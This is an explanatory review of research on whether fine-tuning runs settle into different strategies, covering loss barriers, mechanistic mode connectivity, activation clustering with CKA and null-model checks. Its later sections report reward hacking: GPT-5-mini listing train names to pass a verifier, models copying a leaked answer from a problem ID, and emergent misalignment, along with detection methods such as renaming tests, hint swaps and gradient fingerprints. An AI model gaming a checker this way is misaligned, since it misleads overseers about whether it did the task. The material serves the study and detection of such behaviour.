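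The smaller group might therefore just be slightly worse trained. Juneja and colleagues reply that every model in it falls at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger group's average on word overlap but only 1 standard deviation below on MNLI. More convincingly, models that do well on the constituent examples tend to do badly on MNLI and most of the other tests, which is hard to explain by overall quality alone. On CoLA, too, the odd model's score on the ordinary test was almost identical to the average of the others. For QQP, Juneja and colleagues concede that the diagnostic set may not capture what separates the groups. They also measured ordinary performance and the gaps on the same validation examples, which makes the link between the two less certain.

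The convexity gap predicted performance on HANS better than barrier height did, and much better than sharpness, which measures how fast the loss rises when the weights change slightly. But the plain distance between two models' weights produced similarly strong groups, so the convexity gap may not be needed. Since distance takes almost no computing, it makes sense to try it before evaluating thousands of mixtures.

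Juneja and colleagues also followed the QQP models through fine-tuning and found that models near the border between groups sometimes drifted into the larger one, while those well inside either group moved further in. They showed this only for QQP. More training would probably not have fixed the models deep inside the smaller group, which suggests that some bad strategies could be detected early.

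The groups depended on the base model and the training procedure. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining, did better on the word-overlap test and formed no clear groups, even though the barriers between its runs were about as high as BERT's. K-means still split the RoBERTa models into two groups, but it would do that with any set of points. With BERT, training the new output layer alone before the rest of the network made the gaps much smaller. The random starting values of that layer may therefore have caused some runs to diverge from the others. Many fine-tunes of today's language models add no such layer.

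### Sameness as shared invariances

A barrier doesn't show what the models on either side of it rely on. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) links barriers to what models rely on, and its definition of sameness is close to the definition of strategy used so far. In the paper, a "mode" is a trained solution with low loss, and a "mechanism" is roughly what a model uses in its input.

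The definition begins with a list of separate attributes behind each input, such as the shape of an object and its background. An intervention sets one attribute to another value and leaves the rest alone. A model is invariant to it if its average loss does not rise when the attribute takes random values. If I(A) is the set of interventions to which model A is invariant, then A and B are mechanistically similar when

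I(A) = I(B).

A model that recognises cows by their shape is invariant to changes in the background, unlike one that recognises them by the grass. Testing one change at a time is enough, because Lubana and colleagues prove that a model invariant to each of two changes is also invariant to both together.

To create two models known to differ, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to each image in a standard dataset, with the box's position indicating the correct label. They trained one network on these images and another on images without boxes. When they moved the boxes to random positions, the first network's accuracy dropped sharply, while the second did as well as before. There was a loss barrier along the straight line between the two networks' weights. The researchers easily found a curved path between them where the loss stayed low, but it did not also stay low on the altered images.

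"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" mainly claims that if two models are not linearly connected, even after accounting for the network's symmetries, they use different mechanisms. Fine-tuning often yields a model that is still linearly connected to its starting point, so if the starting model relies on a shortcut, further training on clean data may leave the shortcut in place.

The RoBERTa models are a difficult case for this claim because they had barriers of the usual height but formed no clear groups. They may differ in some way that HANS doesn't test, but nobody has shown what it is. The claim also doesn't imply that two linearly connected models must use the same mechanism. A barrier is a good reason to look for a difference in strategy, but proving that difference requires changing the input.

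The definition depends on the list of attributes, so two models may count as the same until someone adds an attribute that separates them. It also treats invariance as all or nothing. A model that relies mostly on shape and a little on background falls into the same class as one with the opposite balance, because neither is invariant to either change. For comparing real runs, reporting how far the loss rises under each intervention is more informative than reporting only whether each model is invariant.

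### Reordered neurons and curved paths

Lubana and colleagues allow for symmetries because two networks can compute exactly the same thing with different weights. Swapping two units within a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves the output the same.

Reordering hidden units can create a barrier between two networks that compute the same function. Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden ReLUs, which block negative values. The incoming weights are 1 and −1, and so are the outgoing weights. One unit handles positive x, the other handles negative x, and the network outputs x. Swapping the units changes both pairs of weights to −1 and 1, and the network still outputs x. But halfway between these two sets of weights, every weight is zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input. A layer of ten units can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

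Before comparing weights, researchers look for the reordering that best matches the units of one network to those of the other. With image classifiers this often removes the barrier between the networks, and some have suggested that ordinary training always finds the same solution apart from the order of its units. However, Lubana and colleagues' two networks stayed disconnected even after matching. Juneja and colleagues found that the best match for the units of their BERT models was the original order. This is expected when all the runs start from the same pretrained model, because its units already have their roles. The groups are therefore unlikely to be an accident of ordering, although the method may have missed a better match. Reordering is a much bigger problem for networks that start from different random weights.

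A straight line is only one path between two models' weights, whatever the order of their units. Juneja and colleagues joined BERT models from opposite groups by a curved path along which the MNLI loss hardly changed, but the loss on the misleading word-overlap examples rose to a peak. Lubana and colleagues also joined their image networks by a curved path along which the loss hardly changed.

Newer methods find such paths even between networks that begin from unrelated random weights. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) start at one network and move one layer's weights a little towards the other network's. They rescale the layer so that its weights keep the same spread, train for a few steps to bring the loss back down, and repeat. They work through the layers one at a time, usually in the order in which data passes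 through them, and don't reorder any units. They tested at least ten pairs of networks for each of three kinds of image classifier, and the training loss along the paths never rose above 0.1. With extra tuning, one path stayed below 0.006. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3, and in their four runs of an older method, the paths peaked between 0.5 and 1.5.

Tian and colleagues suggest that all solutions found by ordinary training may belong to a single connected region of low loss, although they know of no theory that would prove it. If they are right, these solutions do not lie in separate basins, and we can infer almost nothing about two models' strategies from the existence of some path between them. The search for a path trains the network at each step, so it can keep the loss low while the network changes from one strategy to another. In one kind of network, the loss on test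 images rose along the path while the training loss stayed low, so the networks along the path did not all generalise equally well.

The straight line is still informative because the search can't bend it to avoid high loss. A connected region is also consistent with the trapping that Juneja and colleagues saw. A winding path of low loss may exist between two groups, but training follows the slope of the loss, and a flat path has no slope to move it towards the other end.

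### How often runs diverge

BERT is small and old by 2026 standards, and the groups that Juneja and colleagues found did not appear even in its close relative RoBERTa. Later results are mixed.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) report the clearest splits between runs in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small language models from scratch to turn English statements into questions, with 80 seeds for each setting. The question examples in training fitted two rules equally well. One rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, as English does, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "The dog that can bark will run", the English rule gives "Will the dog that can bark run?" and the first-auxiliary rule gives "Can the dog that bark will run?". On test sentences like this, a model scores 100% if it always follows the English rule and 0% if it always follows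 the first-auxiliary rule.

When the other training sentences mostly favoured the English rule, most six-layer runs scored 100% but some scored 0%. Some runs learned the rival rule even when all the other sentences favoured the English one. Scores for three-layer models instead formed one broad peak around 70%, so these models followed neither rule consistently. The coin agents had all resolved a similar tie in the same way, but here the outcome depended on the seed.

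In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, with random values. They then trained it further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions, again with 80 seeds. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs split into two groups. One group scored close to zero because it had not learned to give a valid choice, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. With a higher share of questions, or with a model three times as large, all the runs learned to give a valid choice.

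The Qwen split separates runs that learned a skill from runs that didn't, which is not quite the same as two strategies with equal scores. But it shows that the usual record of training can miss a split. The general training loss had a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds, while a histogram of scores on the particular skill showed two groups. A statistical test for more than one peak confirmed both this split and the one in question formation. Both splits remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of right and wrong answers, so a strict pass mark hadn't created them. However, one experiment trained new models and the other replaced whole layers, which most fine-tunes don't do.

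van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, report much more stability in pretraining. They studied 50 runs of Pythia, an open family of language models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Both the initial weights and the way documents filled each training batch differed between seeds. Accuracy on standard tests was nevertheless very similar within each size. Only two runs fell clearly outside the normal range, both at the largest size, and both had had sudden spikes in their loss during training.

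Their individual answers agreed less well. van der Wal and colleagues compared each run with one reference run of the same size using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The agreement score between runs is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled near 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, a score of 0.5 would mean that two runs give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Some of the disagreement is probably guessing, since models of this size do no better than chance on several of the tests. The runs are therefore alike on average but differ on many individual questions, and we would need a diagnostic set to tell whether any of those differences amount to a strategy.

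Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative solutions in a much larger model and found no convincing ones. Their paper, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of harmful example also makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion weights, on risky financial advice. They used LoRA, which trains small added sets of weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. To push the model towards other solutions, they changed how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one fitted the training data better than the other and still gave safer answers elsewhere.

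With 24 general questions, the largest such advantage was almost 19 points on a 100-point scale of harmlessness, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence of a new strategy. It shrank to 4 points with 200 questions, and was about 2 points on a separate set of 320 questions about harmful topics. When each score is noisy, the largest difference among many pairs of runs will look impressive, so an apparent new strategy needs a second test on fresh questions.

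Zhang and colleagues tested one recipe on one dataset, and varied the learning schedule without reporting repeated seeds. They can't tell whether their runs reached the same solution or different ones that are equally misaligned, because a safety score alone would not distinguish these and they did not measure the loss on the lines between the runs' weights.

It is hard to name a typical share q from these experiments. Runs diverged most clearly when the training data fitted two rules equally well, when the model was only just able to learn a skill, or when training started with new random layers. None of the experiments trained a language model on reward. In that kind of training, chance also determines which strategies a run tries early enough for training to strengthen them. Teams will need to measure their own q when they fine-tune with reward, or when they fine-tune to change what a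 model believes about its grader.

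## Group runs by their activations

To measure how often fine-tuning produces each strategy, a team has to assign every run to a strategy. Diagnostic sets and loss barriers only partly do this, but the team can also compare the runs' activations, the numbers each model computes on the way to its answer. If some runs work out the answer to a maths problem and others copy it from the ID, their activations should differ, and runs that use the same strategy should have similar activations.

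The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs and give the same ones to every run.
2. Record each run's activations at chosen layers and positions in the text.
3. Put the activations into a form that can be compared across runs.
4. Compute a distance between every pair of runs, which makes 45 distances for ten runs.
5. Apply a clustering method to the distances.
6. Test whether the groups are real and whether their members behave differently.

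A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a list of activations, often several thousand numbers, for every token. Researchers usually keep only a few of these lists, such as the one for the last token before the answer begins. If each run writes its own solution first, the activations also reflect the solution's wording, so two runs with the same method may look different because one solution is wordier. Giving every run the same written solution avoids this, although some runs then process text they would never have produced. Choosing the layer before looking at any groups is best, because in a model with 32 layers, one may well show clear groups by chance.

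### Making the runs comparable

Suppose unit 17 in one network responds strongly to even numbers. In a network that started from different random weights, unit 230 might respond to them instead. As with the weights, reordering the units changes the list of activations but not the output.

The response is often spread across many units. When the next layer begins by multiplying the activations by a weight matrix, one can rotate the activations and build the opposite rotation into the matrix without changing the output. One network might therefore keep a piece of information in one unit while another spreads it over hundreds. Comparing the two unit by unit would show a large difference even if they compute the same thing.

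One remedy is to compare runs with a measure that ignores both reordering and rotation, as Qian and Pehlevan did for small networks in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025). Another is to reduce each run to summary numbers, such as how many distinct states it passes through, and compare those.

Fine-tunes of one base model allow a third approach. Their units start with the same roles and, as the BERT runs suggest, mostly keep them. One can therefore use the base model's units as shared coordinates, or subtract the base model's activations on the same input x:

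Δ(x) = h_run(x) − h_base(x).

The subtraction leaves the effect of fine-tuning, which includes harmless changes, such as a new answer format, as well as any change of strategy. The subtraction becomes less reliable the longer the fine-tuning lasts, so it is worth checking whether the original order of units is still the best match.

### A similarity score with a worked example

A common measure that ignores reordering and rotation is linear CKA, short for centred kernel alignment. Put one run's activations in a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and subtract from each column its average. Do the same for the other run to get Y. Then

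CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ ),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The top of the fraction is large when units in one run rise and fall together with units in the other, and the bottom scales the result to between 0 and 1.

CKA can also be computed from a table for each run showing how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two runs' tables. Reordering or rotating a run's units doesn't change these similarities, so the score stays the same. The two runs can have different numbers of units.

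We can reduce the maths problems with a leaked answer to two features. The first, d, is +1 if the correct answer is even and −1 if it is odd. The second, h, is +1 if the number in the ID is even and −1 if it is odd. Run A has one unit that carries d, run B has one unit that carries h, and run C has two units, one for each feature.

In training the ID is always right, so h = d on every input. A and B then have identical activations, and C has two copies of the same column. On the four crossed inputs, where each value of d occurs once with each value of h, the columns become

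d = (+1, +1, −1, −1) and h = (+1, −1, +1, −1).

Multiplying them entry by entry and adding gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so A and B have a CKA of 0. For A and C, the top of the fraction is 4² = 16 and the bottom is 4 × √(4² + 4²) ≈ 22.6, so their CKA is 0.71.

| Pair | Training inputs (h = d) | Crossed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.71 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.71 |

No clustering method could separate these runs by their activations on the training inputs. The inputs determine what the comparison can detect, so the diagnostic sets that distinguish strategies by behaviour are also the right inputs for recording activations.

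The score of 0.71 is equally ambiguous. C encodes both features, but we don't know which of them its answer depends on. If it ignores h, it has the same strategy as A, and if it ignores d, it has the same strategy as B. CKA is 0.71 in either case, because it measures the similarity of the activations and not how later layers use them.

Two runs can also have a low CKA even though they use the same strategy. Qian and Pehlevan point out that CKA can be arbitrarily close to 0 when one network keeps the other's solution in part of its activity and the rest is irrelevant to the task. For example, if run D has one unit that carries d, as in A, and a second that carries an unrelated feature three times as strongly, the CKA of A and D on balanced inputs is 1/√(1 + 3⁴), or about 0.11. Qian and Pehlevan suggest using linear regression to test how well each network's activations predict the other's.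 D predicts A perfectly, while A predicts only 10% of the variance in D, so D contains everything A has and something more.

Fine-tunes of one base model have the reverse problem: they can look similar because of features they inherited, even if fine-tuning changed them in different ways. Suppose two runs inherit a feature of size 10 from the base model, and fine-tuning adds a feature d of size 1 to one run and a feature h of size 1 to the other. If all three features are unrelated on the chosen inputs, the CKA of the two runs is 0.9999. After subtracting the base model's activations from each run's, it is 0.

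Too few inputs can also raise the score. Two tables of random numbers, each with 100 inputs and 4,096 units, have an expected CKA of about 0.98, because with so many units every input is about equally different from every other in both tables. Recomputing the score after shuffling one run's inputs shows how much of it comes from this effect.

### Solution types in recurrent networks

The fullest count of strategies across runs comes from recurrent networks, which update an internal state step by step and are small enough to study exhaustively. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) began with a network of two units and four weights. Its state had to travel from the point (1, 0) to the point (0, 1) in ten units of time. Across 10,000 random starts, some networks settled near the target, others kept circling past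 it, and others passed through it and then decayed to zero. All of these score well at time ten, but running them a little longer shows which is which.

Turner and colleagues then trained 400 larger networks on each of three tasks. In interval reproduction, the network receives two pulses, called Ready and Set, and has to produce its own pulse as long after Set as Set came after Ready. In interval discrimination, it reports which of two intervals was longer, and in delayed discrimination, which of two pulses was stronger. They describe the settings as identical, though the networks had from 20 to 50 units.

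Some networks solved interval reproduction by following the same path of internal states during both waits. The Set pulse returned them to an earlier point on the path, and they answered when they reached its end. Other networks used separate regions of state space for the two waits and tracked the first wait with an oscillation. Networks of the first kind answered even if the Set pulse was very late, because the path led to an answer with or without the pulse. Testing with delays longer than any in training therefore distinguished the two kinds.

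Turner and colleagues sorted all 400 networks by their behaviour instead of clustering their activations. They ran each network for a long time, with and without input, and condensed its behaviour into a small graph. Each node stands for states with the same output, past and future, and each arrow stands for a change of state. Networks with the same graph count as one type.

| Task | Most common types | Share of the 400 networks |
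|---|---|---|
| Interval reproduction | 4 | 93% |
| Interval discrimination | 4 | 88% |
| Delayed discrimination | 8 | 69% |

A type that arises in 1% of runs has less than a 2% chance of never appearing in 400 runs, so the list of common types is probably complete for these settings. The list doesn't carry over to other architectures. The most common type among networks built from gated units, a more elaborate design, was absent or nearly absent from the plain networks.

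Turner and colleagues also tested whether activations on ordinary training inputs reveal a network's type. They measured features such as the curvature of the path and the angle between the paths during the two waits. They then trained a classifier on 90% of the networks and tested it on the rest, repeating this 50 times. The classifier did better than chance, but for interval reproduction it confused the two most common types, which differ only in what happens after the answer. Training inputs don't show that difference, which is the same problem as in the leaked-answer table.

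### What selects among the types

Some tasks produce only one type of solution. In the 2025 paper, Qian and Pehlevan trained networks to add up one of two noisy signals, with a cue indicating which one. They used ten seeds at each of four scales for the initial weights, and all 40 networks found the same solution, in which each cue has a line of stable states and the network's state moves along it as the total grows. Turner and colleagues had also found only differences of degree on this task. They conjecture that it leaves little room for different solutions because the output has to be right at every moment, whereas their other three tasks require an informative output only at the end. If they are right, fine-tuning on a checked final answer also leaves room for different solutions.

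A second type of solution existed, although none of the 40 runs produced it. Qian and Pehlevan found it by training more networks with a penalty for activity that could linearly predict an ordinary network's activity. These networks also learned the task, but they used oscillations instead of lines of stable states. On some of the paper's tasks, such networks did better than ordinary ones in difficult or unfamiliar conditions. A count of clusters therefore covers only the solutions that a training procedure produces, which can be a small part of the near-optimal set.

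When Qian and Pehlevan mapped the distances between the networks' dynamics in the same experiment, the 40 ordinary networks tended to group by the scale of their initial weights, even though they all used one solution. The distances within this ordinary population looked tiny next to the penalised networks, but someone without that comparison might have reported several strategies.

Training is biased towards a single solution partly because it tends to favour small weights. In *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (2026), Qian and Pehlevan study a network that receives a number and must reproduce it after a delay. They optimise the network directly for small weights, little activity or a mixture of the two, instead of training many seeds. Optimising for small weights produces one steady pattern of activity that holds the number throughout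 the delay. When they optimise for little activity, the number instead passes along a chain of patterns, and the activity carrying it becomes large only shortly before the network must reproduce it. This chain also amplifies noise, so requiring robustness to noise makes the network less likely to use the chain.

In the networks with little activity, the patterns that account for most of the variance are not the ones that affect the output most. Measures such as CKA give the most weight to high-variance patterns, so in these networks they would mostly compare activity that has little effect on the output. This is a more serious version of the problem with run C.

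Some networks also don't fit a single label. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks of 100 units each, with different seeds, to switch between four rhythms ranging from slow to fast. A network can change rhythm by activating different units, by shifting average activity, or by changing the timing between units so that some of their oscillations cancel. Individual networks combined these mechanisms, and which one they used for a given pair of rhythms varied between runs. In every run, though, the slowest rhythm had its own population of units. Two runs could therefore share a strategy for one switch and differ on another. Averaging distances over all inputs would obscure this, so it is safer to compute them separately for each kind of input.

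### Checking that the groups are real

Groups found where none exist can look convincing. Suppose the runs lie evenly spread along a line from 0 to 1, with no gap anywhere. Their variance is 1/12. K-means with two groups cuts the line in the middle, and the variance within each half is

(1/2)² / 12 = 1/48,

a quarter of the original. The two groups thus remove 75% of the variance, which sounds like strong evidence for two strategies, and there are none. With k groups the share is 1 − 1/k², so three remove 89% and four remove 94%.

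Researchers can compare such numbers with results from a null model. They generate datasets of artificial runs with the same overall spread as the real runs but no built-in groups, put each dataset through the same pipeline, and record how tight the resulting groups are. If the real runs also came from the null model, there would be a 1 in 100 chance of their groups being tighter than those in all of 99 artificial datasets. The pipeline has to include every choice made in analyzing the real runs, such as picking the layer with the clearest groups.

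The shape of the null model also matters. If runs are scattered along a line in a bell curve, splitting them into two groups removes only about 64% of the variance. Splitting evenly spread runs would remove clearly more, even though they have no groups either. It helps to try several shapes, or to test directly for a gap with few runs in it, as Zhao and colleagues did by testing their scores for more than one peak.

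The next step is to check whether the groups are stable by repeatedly leaving out a random fifth of the runs, clustering the rest again, and measuring how often two runs from the same group stay together. If the runs form a round cloud, the direction of the cut is arbitrary and changes as runs drop out. If they are spread evenly along a line, however, the cut always falls near the middle and only the runs closest to it change sides, so stable groups can still be artificial. Restarting k-means on the same data is an even weaker check, because it tests only the effect of the algorithm's starting point.

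The number of groups also needs a justification. The variance within groups falls with every group one adds, so it can't decide the matter. A common alternative is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = m · ln(n) − 2 · ln(L),

where m is the number of fitted parameters, n the number of data points, and L the probability of the data under the fitted model. Lower is better, so an extra group has to improve the fit enough to pay for its parameters. A single group should be among the options. Even so, BIC only ranks the models on offer. With enough points spread evenly on a line, it will prefer several bell curves to one, because no single bell curve is flat.

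The most convincing check is whether the groups also differ in behaviour that wasn't used to form them. Juneja and colleagues grouped their BERT models by the loss on ordinary examples, then found that the groups differed on HANS. For the maths models, one could cluster activations on some crossed problems and then see which runs give the ID's answer on new ones. A match is weaker evidence when there are few runs. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in ten ways, so a split would match the behaviour perfectly by luck one time in ten. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so a perfect match is hard to dismiss as luck.

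It takes little extra work to include runs with a known strategy, such as one model trained with the leaked answer and one without. These runs show whether the method can detect the difference and how large it is. Comparing the groups with final reward, answer length and the scale of any new weights is also little work, and would catch clusters like those in Qian and Pehlevan's map.

### Clusters of moments, answers and sentences

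Most recent work that clusters activations has grouped something smaller than a run. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, trained agents with reinforcement learning to find an invisible goal in a simulated maze. In each episode, a wall either blocked a shortcut or left it open, with a fixed probability that differed between agents. Either route earned a reward of 1, although discounting favoured the shorter one. All agents soon did equally well with the shortcut closed. When it was open, agents trained with it open in at least 30% of episodes ended up taking it nearly every time, while those trained with it open in 10% took it about half the time.

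They applied k-means twice, but never to whole agents. First they mapped where in the maze each unit was active, pooled the maps from all agents at 36 checkpoints (copies saved during training), and divided the maps into 12 groups. Some groups responded to the corridor leading to the goal and others to the corner where the goal was. The groups came in opposite pairs, because a unit can represent a place by being either more or less active there. Repeated runs of k-means produced similar groups.

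Liu and Borisyuk then took the activations of one agent's 64 recurrent units at every moment of its evaluation episodes, compressed them to two dimensions and divided the moments into four groups. Moments on the way to the shortcut often fell into a different group from moments on the long route, even when the agent was in much the same place. The compression method is designed to preserve local distances, so the distances it shows between far-apart groups are less reliable. The researchers therefore measured the distance between the two kinds of moment in the original 64 dimensions, and found that it grew with shortcut use.

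An agent can see the pink wall only when the shortcut is closed, so the groups might reflect what the agent sees rather than the route it plans. To check this, the measurement was repeated with open episodes only, and also along prescribed paths. In agents that encountered an open shortcut in 80% of episodes, the separation between groups kept growing after shortcut use had levelled off at around 90%. A change in what the agents saw would not easily explain this growth.

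Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, grouped language models' written answers and followed the groups through reinforcement learning. They sampled solutions to maths problems from Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. They then ran each problem and solution through the base model, which had not yet had reinforcement learning, and averaged its activations over early and middle parts of the solution. They clustered these averages with a Dirichlet process mixture, which estimates the number of groups as part of the fit. After reading examples from each group, they merged groups that contained the same kind of solution, leaving seven candidate strategies.

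Cui and colleagues then tested each candidate group by prompting the model with example solutions from the group or a short description of its strategy, and checking whether the new answers moved into that group's region. Placebo instructions of similar length had almost no effect. Five candidates passed: breaking the problem into steps, setting up equations, applying a formula, working backwards from the answer, and considering what would change if a condition were different. Descriptions had 88% of the effect of full examples. This is a better check than most clusters get, but an instruction to set up equations changes the text that the base model reads. The test therefore shows that the groups correspond to kinds of solution one can ask for, but leaves open whether the model computes its answers differently.

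To follow a strategy during training, Cui and colleagues kept the base model's activations and the original groups fixed, so that a change could not come from the measuring instrument. They compared answers with and without the instruction at each checkpoint. If the difference shrinks, either the model now uses the strategy unprompted, or the instruction no longer works. They separate these with the ratio

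ι = (unprompted share now − unprompted share at the start) / (prompted share at the start − unprompted share at the start).

Suppose that at the start, 10% of answers used a strategy without the instruction and 50% used it with the instruction. If the unprompted share is now 30%, ι is 0.5. If the difference between prompted and unprompted answers has also shrunk by 80%, the remaining 0.3 (0.8 − 0.5) counts as lost access. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the models absorbed some strategies and lost access to others before absorbing them.

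The groups were also somewhat related to success. When a model's first attempts at a problem all failed, switching to the best alternative strategy solved more problems than continuing with its usual one. The researchers picked the best alternative with hindsight, which inflates the advantage. A training method that had to choose among the five strategies without hindsight solved 26% of problems that the base model had failed 16 times, compared with 17% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 19% when five generic instructions replaced the discovered ones.

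This design compares answers and checkpoints from a single seed, so it can't show how often runs diverge. The coordinates come from the base model's activations on each solution, so two checkpoints that write the same solution get the same coordinates even if their internal computations differ. Fixed coordinates are good for following known strategies, but because Cui and colleagues never refitted the groups, a strategy that first appears during training would be assigned to an existing group.

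*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) used each model's own activations. It compared three base models with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained on that reasoning model's output. It also compared Qwen2.5-32B with its reasoning counterpart, QwQ-32B. Each pair shows a model before and after reasoning training. The study did not compare repeated training runs or models with equal reward.

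They recorded activations at the end of every sentence of a written solution and compressed them with a small network that gives neighbouring sentences similar coordinates. They then fitted a model in which the solution is always in one of several hidden states. In state s, the coordinates z change from one sentence to the next according to

z(t+1) = A_s · z(t) + b_s + noise,

so each state has its own rule of movement. BIC chose the number of states. As the coordinates and states belong to one model each, Harrasse and colleagues compared summary numbers. One was the effective number of states, which is 4 if a model uses four states equally and about 1.2 if it spends 97% of its time in one of them.

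| Model pair | Effective states, base | Effective states, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60 | 5.30 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.00 | 5.80 |
| Llama 8B | 4.60 | 4.65 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25 | 5.59 |

The increase is large for two pairs and negligible for Llama. Despite the paper's title, persistence, the tendency to stay in the same state from one sentence to the next, rose clearly only in Llama (from 0.70 to 0.82), but it also rose somewhat in the largest pair. Harrasse and colleagues found that moves between states became less random in all four pairs, which was the most consistent change.

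Harrasse and colleagues ran more checks than the researchers in the other studies here. The differences remained when they used only problems both models solved, so correctness alone doesn't explain them. The differences also remained when the compression step no longer favoured neighbouring sentences. When the researchers shuffled the sentences, the fitted states predicted the next activations worse than a single rule did, which shows that the states depend on the order of the reasoning.

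It is less clear that the states are discrete. Harrasse and colleagues kept the fitted rules but swapped the state labels at random, and prediction became much worse. The evenly spread line would also pass this test, because predicting each run's position from the average of the wrong half gives an error more than three times the total variance. BIC has a similar weakness, since several straight-line rules will approximate a smooth curve better than one rule does. A null model with smooth change and no states would help settle this.

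The states helped predict which solutions would fail. Harrasse and colleagues sampled four partial solutions, continued the one with the best combined score, based largely on the states, and combined it with fresh attempts. This beat a standard method of voting among complete solutions in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 4.5 percentage points across all 12. Several gains were smaller than the variation between repeats. The largest gain was 12.5 points, over a baseline with a standard deviation of 21.7. Some of the benefit may also come from the other parts of the score, so the results are only moderate evidence that the states mark differences in how a model reasons.

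## Group individual answers within one model

A model may solve the easy problems and copy the answers to the rest. A single label for the run is then wrong for many of its answers, and the model's average activations represent neither strategy. Researchers have to sort the answers individually, and they can't use the reward to do so because every answer earned the same one.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found mixtures like this in OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Each task described some trains and asked for a general rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". GPT-5-mini sometimes listed the eastbound trains by name instead, which satisfies a checker that only tests answers on the trains in the task. It did this 84 times at its highest reasoning setting, 32 times at medium and never at low. At the highest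 setting, 70% of the lists came from the hardest quarter of the tasks.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* attributes 8.2% to 44.1% of frontier models' correct answers on hard science questions to invalid shortcuts such as guessing or numerical search. The share was 2.2% on common problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions.

### Changing the names or the hint

Helff and colleagues sort the train answers by renaming every train and car, then applying the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails. The test needs no access to the model's internals and examines the same answer that earned the reward. It also catches lists disguised as rules, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 1_1". But it only works when the answer is a rule that a program can apply to changed data.

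The answer to a maths problem is a number, which doesn't show how the model reached it, so Wang and colleagues change the prompt. They put a wrong number in the problem ID as a false hint and ask the model again. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* uses a version of this test that counts an answer as genuine if the model is right with both the correct and the false hint, and as a hack if it is right only with the correct one.

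Hint-swapping requires knowing where the leak is, so it is mainly useful for providing correct labels to test other methods. It also labels the model's behaviour on a problem rather than the original answer, because the model has to write a new one. Suppose a model ignores the ID and solves a problem 70% of the time. After one correct answer, a single rerun with a wrong hint would fail 30% of the time and mislabel that answer as a hack. Several reruns with each hint would distinguish chance failures from copying, as would checking whether the new answer matches the false hint. Even then, the swap only shows that the model relies on the ID. Tests that change the model's beliefs are needed to find out whether it copies because of what it expects the grader to reward.

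### From an answer to a fingerprint

In April 2026, *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* introduced GRIFT, a method that sorts answers without changing the prompt. It uses the gradient, which describes how each weight would need to change to make a given answer more likely. If copying an answer and solving the problem use the network differently, reinforcing a copied answer should require different weight changes from reinforcing one the model worked out.

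For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, including the written reasoning, the loss is

L(y | x) = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The gradient of this loss has one number per weight, about three billion for the maths model. GRIFT reduces it in three steps.

It begins by choosing the five layers where the network changes its representation the most. For each layer, the researchers measure the cosine similarity between its activations and those of the previous layer, token by token, and average this over all the answers. They keep the five layers with the lowest average similarity.

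They then add small LoRA adapters to the attention weights of those layers and compute the gradient only for the adapters. Restricting the adapters to five layers reduced the time per answer from 10.2 minutes to 2.8 and also made the sorting more accurate. Using all the model's weights took 120 minutes.

Finally, they compress the adapter gradient to 1,024 values by multiplying it by a fixed table of random numbers, then scale the result to length 1. This random projection roughly preserves angles, so two gradients with a cosine similarity of 0 will typically still be within about 0.03 of 0 afterwards. Scaling removes the gradient's size, so the fingerprint records only its direction.

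K-means then splits the fingerprints into two groups. Once the researchers know which group contains the hacks, they compute a score for each answer from its squared distances to the two centres:

S = exp(−d_hack) / ( exp(−d_hack) + exp(−d_genuine) ).

An answer with a squared distance of 0.4 from the non-hacking centre and 1.2 from the hacking centre has a score of 0.301 / (0.301 + 0.670) = 0.31. The formula gives membership of the hacking group, so 0.31 means the answer is closer to the non-hacking centre. The paper's introduction describes the score the other way round, as higher for non-hacking answers.

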